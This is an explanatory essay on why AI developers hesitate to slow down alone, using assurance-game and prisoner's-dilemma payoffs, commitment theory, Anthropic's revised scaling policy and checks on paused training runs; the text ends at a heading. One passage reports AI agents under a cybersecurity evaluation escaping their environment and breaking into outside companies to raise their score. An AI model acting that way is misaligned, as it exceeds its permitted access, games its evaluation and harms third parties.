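# Verifiable first moves and cooperation among AI developers who distrust each other

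## Why each company waits for the others to slow down

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also called xAI. That year, several of their leaders said publicly that development should slow down. But each company is reluctant to slow down while the others continue, and each has some reason to doubt that the others would stop. A possible way out is a first move, which is a sacrifice or binding commitment that one developer makes before any rival has agreed to match it, such as halting a training run or letting outside reviewers into the building. Whether rivals would respond to such a move depends a good deal on why they are waiting.

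### Stages of development, pausing and pacing

A model passes through several stages, and a promise to slow down may cover only one of them. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns general abilities from a very large body of data, on thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which they set it tasks such as repairing a program, score the results, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. At about this point the company's own staff start to use the model, including to help build its successor. Release to customers comes last. According to Fortune (2026), two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went out of service for several weeks to comply with export controls. Such a suspension takes a product away from customers but need not slow the training of the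 next one.

A pause stops a specified kind of work, such as pretraining, for a fixed or indefinite period. Pacing is milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes it as slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up, and says explicitly that training would continue.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, define the two words mathematically. Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that has reached the threshold paces by moving along it at speed g. If g is 0.6, pacing means developing at six tenths of full speed. A firm already 3 units above the threshold would have to pause for 3/0.6 = 5 units of time before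 the threshold caught up, and its existing models would continue to pose a risk throughout the pause.

### How slowing down became a live question

Proposals to slow AI development go back at least to 2023. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they made little sense then, because models were so weak that studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind in 2026, partly because AI had begun to do much of the work of building AI, and published a three-step plan for pacing development. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That figure comes from the company itself and measures code rather than research. Still, if each model speeds up work on the next, capabilities could advance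 faster than people can check them.

His other reason was an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their closed environment and reached the open internet. Trying to raise their score, they broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The economic damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm, and that milder incidents had happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

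Shortly after the incident came to light, 1,171 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in case the world came to need them, but did not call for a pause. They wrote that the obstacle to pacing is that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration."

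### The payoffs of restraint and racing

In a simple model, two developers must each choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below stand for everything a company's leaders care about, including revenue, standing and the chance that something goes badly wrong. The first number in each pair is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
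|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4, 4 | 0, (3 or 5) |
| Company races | (3 or 5), 0 | 2, 2 |

The figures are illustrative. Each company would rather both hold back (4 each) than both race (2 each), and does worst if it holds back alone. The payoff for racing while the other holds back remains open.

If racing alone pays 3, the companies are in an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. A company that felt sure of its rival's restraint would restrain itself too, since 4 beats 3. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Its expected payoffs are:

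- restrain: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. At p = 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the company races. At p = 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back.

The threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. If the company restrains itself while its rival races, it gets 0 when it could have had 2, a loss of 2. If it races while its rival restrains itself, it gets 3 when it could have had 4, a loss of 1. Because the first mistake loses twice as much, the company will restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least twice as likely to show restraint as to race.

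The threshold depends on the stakes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which is about states racing to build superintelligence, uses payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. (The paper's printed table swaps the two mixed cells, but its argument depends on this order.) A state then loses 1 by holding back when its rival races and 8 by racing when its rival holds back, so it needs only p ≥ 1/9 to choose restraint. That supports the paper's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the threshold is low because the paper assumes that a race is nearly as bad as defeat, which not every company's board would accept.

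Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, state the same inequality for AI companies with variables instead of numbers and use it to identify what would make cooperation easier. Apart from trust, a company is more willing to cooperate the more it gains when both hold back, the less it loses by holding back while its rival races, the less it gains by racing while its rival holds back, and the worse it would be for both to race. These factors can matter as much as trust. If a company could hold back in a way that left it with 1 instead of 0 when the rival raced, either mistake would leave it worse off by 1, and the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

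Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The company's expected payoff from racing becomes 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2. Restraint matches this only if 4p ≥ 3p + 2, or p ≥ 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a company that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. In a single round, better information about the rival therefore doesn't help, and the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 on the lone racer, through regulation or liability, would reduce its payoff to 3 and turn the dilemma into the assurance game. Repetition may have a similar effect, as Askell and colleagues point out, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate in later rounds.

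The threshold is harder to reach because there are more than two frontier developers. Suppose restraint pays off only if all four of a company's rivals hold back, and the company thinks each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just under 2/3.

### Three kinds of distrust

The single number p hides several different worries.

A company may doubt its rival's motives. In terms of the table, it cannot tell whether the rival's payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5, and a rival whose payoff is 5 will race whatever it has said. Calls for a slowdown can also serve purposes other than safety. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms. The signatures on the employees' letter are weak evidence of a company's motives, since the employees who sign do not set its strategy.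 A count that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, and he found xAI conspicuously missing. By September Musk too was saying that development should slow, but he gave up nothing by saying so.

A company may also doubt what its rivals are doing now. A rival may sincerely want joint restraint and still be training a new model, perhaps because it suspects others of doing the same. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal use all happen out of sight. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when there is a delay between building a capability and deploying it, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Askell and colleagues add that a company can break an agreement unintentionally or because the agreement was vague. If two companies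 agree to pause training and one continues reinforcement learning on an existing model, each may honestly believe it is right.

Companies also doubt that their rivals will keep holding back. A company that is cautious today may change its mind when a competitor releases something better or when new investors arrive. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large stock-market flotations in 2026, although OpenAI said it would not list that year while it continued its safety work. Old promises can also have loopholes. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, but it did not say who would decide whether a rival met that description.

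Multiplying the probabilities gives a rough measure of how these doubts combine. Suppose a company sees an 85% chance that its rival wants joint restraint, an 85% chance that a rival with such motives is holding back now, and an 85% chance that it will continue. None of the three doubts looks serious alone, but the product is about 61%, below the threshold of 2/3. Perfect inspection of present conduct would raise the second figure to 100% and the product to about 72%, which is enough. But if the other two figures were 80%, even perfect inspection would raise the product only to 64%, and the company would still race.

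The rival is making the same calculation. A company that is willing to restrain itself may still race because it thinks the rival does not trust it and will therefore race too. Public statements can thus matter even when they are not binding. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

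### Which game the developers are in

Most commentary assumes that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios called their position a classic case. The evidence is mostly that no company wants to slow down alone, but this would also be true in an assurance game, because a company that slows down alone gets 0 in both games. Support for a coordinated slowdown does not show that a company is in an assurance game either. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint (4) to mutual racing (2) and would gladly sign an agreement that bound everyone. To tell the two games apart, we need to know what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

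There is some testimony, though not much, on whether a company would keep racing if its rivals stopped. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, wrote that by default it is in the interest of companies and countries to "push the accelerator all the way down", even where humanity would be better off going slower. That comes close to describing the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei, by contrast, writes in his essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who believes this has little reason to race against rivals who have stopped, but the head of a company would find it convenient to say this whether or not he believed it.

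Models can show what the choice between racing and slowing down depends on, but they cannot settle it. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game, and at high risk only pacing is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern for two states. Both race when the perceived harm from losing control is low. As it rises, their choice first depends on trust, and eventually each would pause on its own. A close contest and a large prize for the winner make racing more likely. Under some conditions only the leader pauses, while the laggard continues in the hope of overtaking. The paper is a preprint, and its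 results for states may not carry over to companies.

Companies may not face a dilemma at all if the risk of disaster is low. In the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, so both do better by racing if there is no risk of disaster. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 times the chance that disaster does not strike. Joint safety therefore yields more only if the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% would disagree about whether there is a problem to solve. The incentive to race could also be weaker than companies suppose. Askell and colleagues note that firms that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and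 if that held for AI, a company would gain less by racing alone.

The payoff table shows the same sensitivity. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 before counting disaster, a disaster would reduce the racing company's payoff by 10, and the other payoffs stay the same. A company that puts the risk at 15%, the figure Roussel and colleagues assume for a race, values racing alone at 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and is in an assurance game. A company that puts it at 5% values racing alone at 4.5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The second company will race, and if the first knows this, it will race too, although both companies would have preferred joint restraint to a race.

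The harm, set at 10, is as uncertain as the probability. It includes only harm to the company itself, and in the Hugging Face incident much of the harm fell on somebody else. The more of the damage a developer expects outsiders to bear, the closer its payoff from racing alone stays to 5. A company can debate its own estimates internally, but it can't directly see its rivals' estimates or how advanced their unreleased models are, so it may not know which game it is playing.

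## What separates a commitment from an announcement

A company that would hold back if its rivals did cannot prove it just by saying so. To persuade them, it has to do something that a company hoping to race alone would not do, or give up the ability to do what they fear.

In a statement of intent, a company tells others what it plans but remains free to change the plan. In a promise, it gives its word to someone, who then has grounds for complaint if the company breaks it. In a commitment, the company changes its own later options or payoffs so that going back becomes impossible or would leave it worse off. A costly signal changes what others believe about the company, because a company with different motives would not have found the act worth the sacrifice.

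One act can do several of these things. A company that sells half its chips can no longer train as fast and has also shown something about its plans. But an act can also have one effect without another. A secret commitment binds the company without changing anybody's beliefs, and a costly pause that ended last month may reveal much about a company's motives without binding it in future. Amodei (2026) makes a statement of intent in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could not tell whether this condition had been met, because it concerns the company's own beliefs.

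### Commitment as a loss of freedom

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how a party can gain by giving up options in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. His limit really is $16,000 now, and a seller who wants a sale has to accept it. The tactic works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't get out of it.

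Schelling was mostly interested in commitments that win better terms from an opponent, but his account of promises is closer to the position of AI companies. He treats a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever the agreement leaves either party with an incentive to cheat. He remarks that few people would lend a corporation money or sign a contract with it if it lacked the "right" to be sued, even though that right looks like a burden.

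Suppose a company arranges to forfeit an amount b if it races. Its payoff from racing falls from 5 to 5 − b if the rival holds back, and from 2 to 2 − b if the rival races. Its payoff from holding back remains 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. If b is more than 1, the company will hold back as long as it expects its rival to do so. If b is more than 2, it will hold back whatever the rival does.

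A larger forfeit makes a commitment firmer but also riskier. A rival whose payoff from racing alone is 3 would respond with restraint, but a rival whose payoff is 5 would race and leave the committed company with 0. Unconditional commitment therefore works well against a nervous rival but badly against an exploitative one. This is one reason companies tend to prefer pledges that depend on what their rivals do.

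The wording of a commitment also matters because, as Schelling points out, any loophole the other side can see weakens it. He also notes that people cannot enforce a bargain about conduct they cannot observe. They may have to tie the bargain to something visible instead, as when an employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort pays him a commission on sales. A promise to "slow capability progress" is therefore difficult to hold anyone to. A promise to keep a named data centre idle until a given date is easier to check, although it captures less of what the rival cares about.

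### Signals that an exploiter would not copy

Here, a sincere company is one that gains 3 from racing alone, and an exploiter is one that gains 5. Could a sincere company prove its sincerity to its rival by spending money?

Without trust, both sides race and each gets 2. If the rival comes to trust a sincere company, both hold back and the sincere company gets 4, a gain of 2. If the rival comes to trust an exploiter, the exploiter races alone and gets 5, a gain of 3. If winning this trust requires a sacrifice that is equally large for both kinds of company, such as a large donation to safety research, a sincere company will sacrifice up to 2 and an exploiter up to 3, so the exploiter will match any sacrifice the sincere company is willing to make. If the required sacrifice were 2.5, only the exploiter would make it, and the donation would be a sign of bad faith.

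A sacrifice separates the sincere company from the exploiter only if it lowers the sincere company's payoff by less than 2 and the exploiter's by more than 3. Leaving training chips idle might do this. A company that means to hold back has less use for the chips, so its payoff might fall by only 1, to 3. A company that needs them for a secret training run might lose 3.5 and end up with 1.5, less than the 2 it could have had by racing openly. This works only if the exploiter has no spare chips elsewhere.

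Open inspection can have a similar effect, but it has to be good. Suppose that inspection lowers any company's payoff by 0.5 through disruption and leaked secrets. A sincere company nets 3.5 and accepts. Let q be the probability that inspectors catch an exploiter in time for its rival to race too, in which case the exploiter gets 2 instead of 5. Its expected payoff is 5(1 − q) + 2q − 0.5, or 4.5 − 3q. Since it would get 2 without inspectors, bluffing is worthwhile unless q exceeds about 83%. If exposure also lowers the exploiter's payoff by 2 through fines and lost customers, its expected payoff falls to 4.5 − 5q, and any chance of detection above 50% will deter it. A penalty can make up for mediocre inspection, at least when the company cannot escape the penalty.

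### Kydd's answer: let the first round of restraint be the signal

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied the same problem between states that fear each other. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the result to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

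His model has two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be larger or smaller than in the second. In each round both sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and between rounds each sees what the other did. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that hostile and benign states lose equally if the other side exploits them. But a hostile state that cooperates in the first round also gives up an immediate chance to exploit the other side, which a benign state doesn't want because it prefers mutual cooperation. Restraint in the first round is therefore a greater sacrifice for the hostile state, as a separating signal must be.

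Cooperation in the first round can show that a state is benign only if the stakes are high enough that hostile states won't cooperate just to cheat later, when there is more to win. The stakes must also be low enough that benign states will take the risk.

The payoffs for AI companies show the same pattern. Suppose each company thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is sincere. Each expects a sincere rival to hold back in the first round and an exploiter to race, and each will trust only a rival that held back. If the first round has 0.9 times the stakes of the second, a sincere company that holds back can expect 0.9 × (0.4 × 4) = 1.44 in the first round and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 in the second, for a total of 4.24. The table gives the totals for three sizes of first round.

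| First-round stakes | Sincere company holds back | Sincere company races | Exploiter holds back | Exploiter races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.12 | 2.48 | 3.52 | 2.64 |
| 0.9 | 4.24 | 4.16 | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.80 | 6.40 | 8.40 |

At 0.2, both kinds of company do better by holding back at first, so restraint doesn't show which kind a company is. At 2, both do better by racing. The sincere company holds back while the exploiter races only at 0.9, and even there each does only slightly better than it would by switching.

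Kydd concludes that sincere states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other, and that deeper distrust only requires a smaller step. In his payoffs, as Yoder and Haynes give them, trust is worth the same to sincere states and exploiters. With the payoffs used here, it is worth more to exploiters, and his conclusion no longer holds in general. When the initial level of trust, t, is below 2/3, the first-round stakes must lie between 3t/(2 − t) and 2t/(2 − 3t) to separate the two kinds. At t = 0.4, the limits are 0.75 and 1. Below t = 2/7, or about 29%, the lower limit exceeds the upper one, so no first step can separate them. Companies that distrust each other this much would need some other signal, such as inspection, which lowers the exploiter's payoff.

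People also reassure each other less readily than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, play the two-round game for small sums of money, with six levels of first-round stakes and three levels of initial trust. As predicted, first-round cooperation was a better signal that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made up less than 60% of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

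But the students cooperated much less than the theory predicted. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60–80% of the time at middling stakes. The students were playing for a dollar a round, and it isn't obvious whether company boards with billions at risk would be more trusting or less. The conditions also favored the theory, because the players knew the payoffs and the odds and saw exactly what their partners had done, whereas AI companies know none of these things with much confidence.

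### Who can let a company off

A signal can persuade a rival of a company's present motives, but motives change. To reassure the rival about the future, the company has to bind itself. How strongly a commitment binds depends on who can undo it and what they would lose by undoing it.

A company might sign a contract to pay a charity 3 if it races. The charity gets nothing while the company holds back, so it would gain by accepting even a small payment to cancel the contract. Schelling saw the same weakness in his buyer's bet, because the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer. He suggests betting with many people, so that finding and persuading them all costs too much. A contract with the rival itself is harder to buy out of. If the company raced alone after its release, the rival would get 0 instead of 4, while the company would gain only 1, too little to compensate the rival.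 However, courts may refuse under competition law to enforce an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce.

Some statements carry legal liability. A company that ignores its own blog post may suffer only embarrassment, but a false statement in a share prospectus can bring lawsuits from investors. The company is generally liable for the falsehood, though, and may lawfully change its mind. If it truthfully announces a pause in March, it can truthfully announce the end of the pause in June. It can therefore drop the plan without anyone's permission, although investors and the press may react badly. If it misdescribed what it was doing, only a court, a regulator or the people suing it can release it from liability, and that may require a large settlement.

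Corporate structure mostly gives directors permission to hold back. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This offers some protection to a board that wants to slow down, but the same board can decide to speed up again after little more than an internal debate. A restriction in the company's charter would be harder to undo, because changing a charter normally requires a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval, which takes time and attracts publicity. But those shareholders would stand to profit if the company raced.

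A company can also hand the decision to an outsider. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks, and trucks with signs announcing that the driver does not control the alarm and the lock. A developer might similarly give an outside body the sole authority to restart a training run, so that the company could resume early only with that body's consent. A reviewer that depends on the company for its income may consent for little in return, while one whose business depends on a reputation for never giving way will demand far more or refuse. If the company can dismiss the reviewer, it only has to find another.

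Reputation needs no legal machinery. Amodei writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account and gives no figures, but if he is right, a company that dropped such a practice would lose some of its recruits. It could still drop the practice without anyone's agreement, and each employee and customer would decide how much they minded.

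How much a developer loses by breaking a public pledge depends on what its audience notices and wants. Schelling observes that pledging one's reputation works only if the audience can see both the original position and the outcome. An employee with shares in the company, or a customer waiting for a better model, may be pleased when a pause ends.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's if-then rules required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make dangerous weapons. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached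 the next level.

Many readers took Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for a binding commitment. By Schelling's standard it was a promise Anthropic could release itself from, though doing so would damage its reputation. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that the company could always revise the policy. The policy's text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

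Anthropic used the exit on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) describes the targets in its new safety roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will grade its own progress towards them. Other parts of the policy became stricter. The company must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let independent experts review the report with few or no redactions. Its models at the time did not yet require that review, although the company had begun trials of it.

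Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models had appeared before such studies could finish. Governments had moved slowly, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company says it could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this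 would defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky expected the retreat from hard commitments to upset some people, and they have a good argument. A promise to pause would have made a difference precisely when competitors pressed on, governments stayed passive and safeguards were expensive. If a promise lapses under these conditions, rivals learn little from it about how the company will behave when restraint puts it at a disadvantage. Schelling argues that a party that gives way on one commitment makes others sceptical of its next one. Anthropic can reply that it changed the policy openly, before its models reached the higher levels, and that rivals would have distrusted it more if it had kept the wording but stretched the meaning.

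Even a revocable promise can change what a company and its rivals do. To comply with its old policy, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But Anthropic says the burden of these safeguards was reasonable, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether such a promise would get a company to pause when pausing meant giving up a lead.

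It is also unclear whether abandoning the old promise hurt the company much. It later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, though investors may have cared about many other things, and some may have liked the company better without the pledge. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July. Some of these changes may have been minor, but the pace shows how easily the company can revise the policy.

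### How well companies kept earlier promises

Anthropic's policy is one company's promise, but the voluntary commitments that the White House began collecting from AI companies in July 2023 allow a wider test. They cover matters such as testing, security and risk reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned eight of these commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies. OpenAI came first with about 83%, while the average was only 54% in one version of the study and 52% in another.

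The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to copy it. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, so the low score may mean that companies neglect promises that are expensive to keep, or that some have excellent security they prefer not to describe. For the same reason, the 54% figure measures how much evidence the companies had given outsiders, not the chance that a company will keep its word. The amount of evidence is closer to what a distrustful rival needs to know.

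In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies also promised to publish policies on how they would assess severe risks and at what thresholds they would act. This promise is harder to score. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy, but Anthropic's experience suggests that even the company may be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* pointed out at the time that the United States had no binding rules to ensure that companies followed through.

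Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the rules that have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A company subject to such a law cannot release itself from the duty to have one, but it still writes much of the content and can revise it.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would go further than current law by requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provide for pacing frontier development. He writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hopes "to formalize" them over time. Until the company or a legislature does so, Anthropic can reverse those steps on its own.

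## What outsiders can check about a paused training run

Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause, so its rivals knew about the change. But a company could claim to be holding back while it trains in secret, or when it has nothing ready to train. Rivals who worry about this want verification, meaning evidence an outsider can use, without relying on the company's word, to tell whether it kept its commitment.

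A good test case is Amodei's announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

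Much of Anthropic's other work continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects went on, although the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one. It had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running a finished model, for example to answer customers). More than 100 others were to follow.

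### What "we have paused" claims

An announcement like this makes several claims at once, and different evidence bears on each.

| Part of the claim | Anthropic's version | Evidence that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Which work stopped | Pretraining of the next model | A large pretraining run under way before January |
| Since when | November, with no day given | Job records showing that the run had already begun |
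| Compared with what plan | A start in November | An internal schedule with a later date |
| What continues | Smaller research projects, among other work | "Small" projects that together use as much computing power as the delayed run |
| What would end it | Enough progress on safety and security by January | None, unless Anthropic publishes a standard |

Anthropic named months rather than days, so the delay could last anywhere from six weeks to about thirteen (1 November to 31 January). The condition for ending it is even vaguer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress, and outsiders cannot check whether it is.

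Other work that continues during a pretraining pause may matter as much as the paused run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws assumed progress would come from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A company can also use one model to improve another. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, in 2024 but kept it in-house, using it to produce training data for a smaller model and to help score that model's answers. A developer with a strong unreleased model could do the same throughout a pretraining pause.

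### How much a check has to prove

Suppose a rival will slow down only if it is at least 2/3 sure that an announced pause is real, and it starts out 40% sure. Out of 100 companies that announce a pause, it would expect 40 to be telling the truth. All 40 real pauses pass a certain check, and so do 25% of the 60 fakes, which is 15. Of the 55 companies that pass, 40 have really paused, or about 73%, so the rival slows down. If 50% of the fakes pass, only 40 of the 70 companies that pass have really paused, or about 57%, so the rival keeps racing.

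For the rival to be 2/3 sure that a pause that passes the check is real, at most 20 of the 60 fakes can pass alongside the 40 real pauses, so the check must catch at least two fakes in three. If the rival had initially thought there was only a 20% chance that a pause was real, at most 10 of 80 fakes could pass, and the check would have to catch at least seven in eight.

Two mediocre checks can be as informative as one good one. If half the fake pauses pass the first check and half of those pass the second, 15 are left and confidence again reaches 73%. But this works only if the second check catches fakes that the first one missed. If both rely on the company's own list of its data centres, a secret run at an unlisted site will pass both.

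Honest companies may also fail the check. If one real pause in ten failed the better check, 36 real pauses and 15 fakes would pass, and a rival could still be about 71% sure that a company that passed had really paused. But four honest companies would be among the 49 that failed, and their rivals would probably treat them as cheats.

### Counting chips

The most direct way to rule out a secret run is to account for all the chips that could perform it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two main ways to show that computing power is not going into a large training run. A company can show that its chips are incapable of such a run, or show what enough of them were doing instead. In the second approach, called compute accounting, inspectors first establish how many chips the company controls, and so how many chip-hours (one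 chip running for one hour) it has available. The company then registers its workloads, and the inspectors check that the entries are true and account for nearly all of those chip-hours.

Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a company's chip-hours to rule out a substantial secret training run. Suppose a company has 600,000 chips and planned to use 100,000 of them for pretraining. Over a six-week pause, or about 1,000 hours, it has 600 million chip-hours, of which the run would have used 100 million. If inspectors can account for 90% of the total, the missing 60 million would be enough to train in secret at 60% of the planned speed. To keep a secret run below a tenth of the planned speed, they would have to account for more than 98%.

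Accounting also fails if the company has chips that inspectors don't know about. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, think a large secret run would be difficult to hide, because going significantly beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The company would have to persuade everyone that it was using those chips for something else, such as lucrative inference. But the professors are discussing a pause that might last a decade, and they concede that such a pause might not hold without a comprehensive census of existing chips. In a six-week pause, a company could only begin such a run, though it would also have to hide it for much less time.

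Outsiders can compile part of a census of computing capacity from public documents. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's suppliers disclose some of the capacity they rent to it. SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement covering two clusters of data centres at $1.25 billion a month, and the data-centre company TeraWulf reports a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. The largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear only within those two suppliers' totals.

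These documents show roughly how much capacity a company has, but not what it runs there. A company can also pause a training run without leaving its chips idle. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes reporting that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $250 billion in total "regardless of actual usage". A company with such large commitments will want to use the freed chips for customers' requests, reinforcement learning or smaller experiments, so an inspector visiting one of its data centres would find busy machines whether or not the pause was real.

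### Reading the power supply

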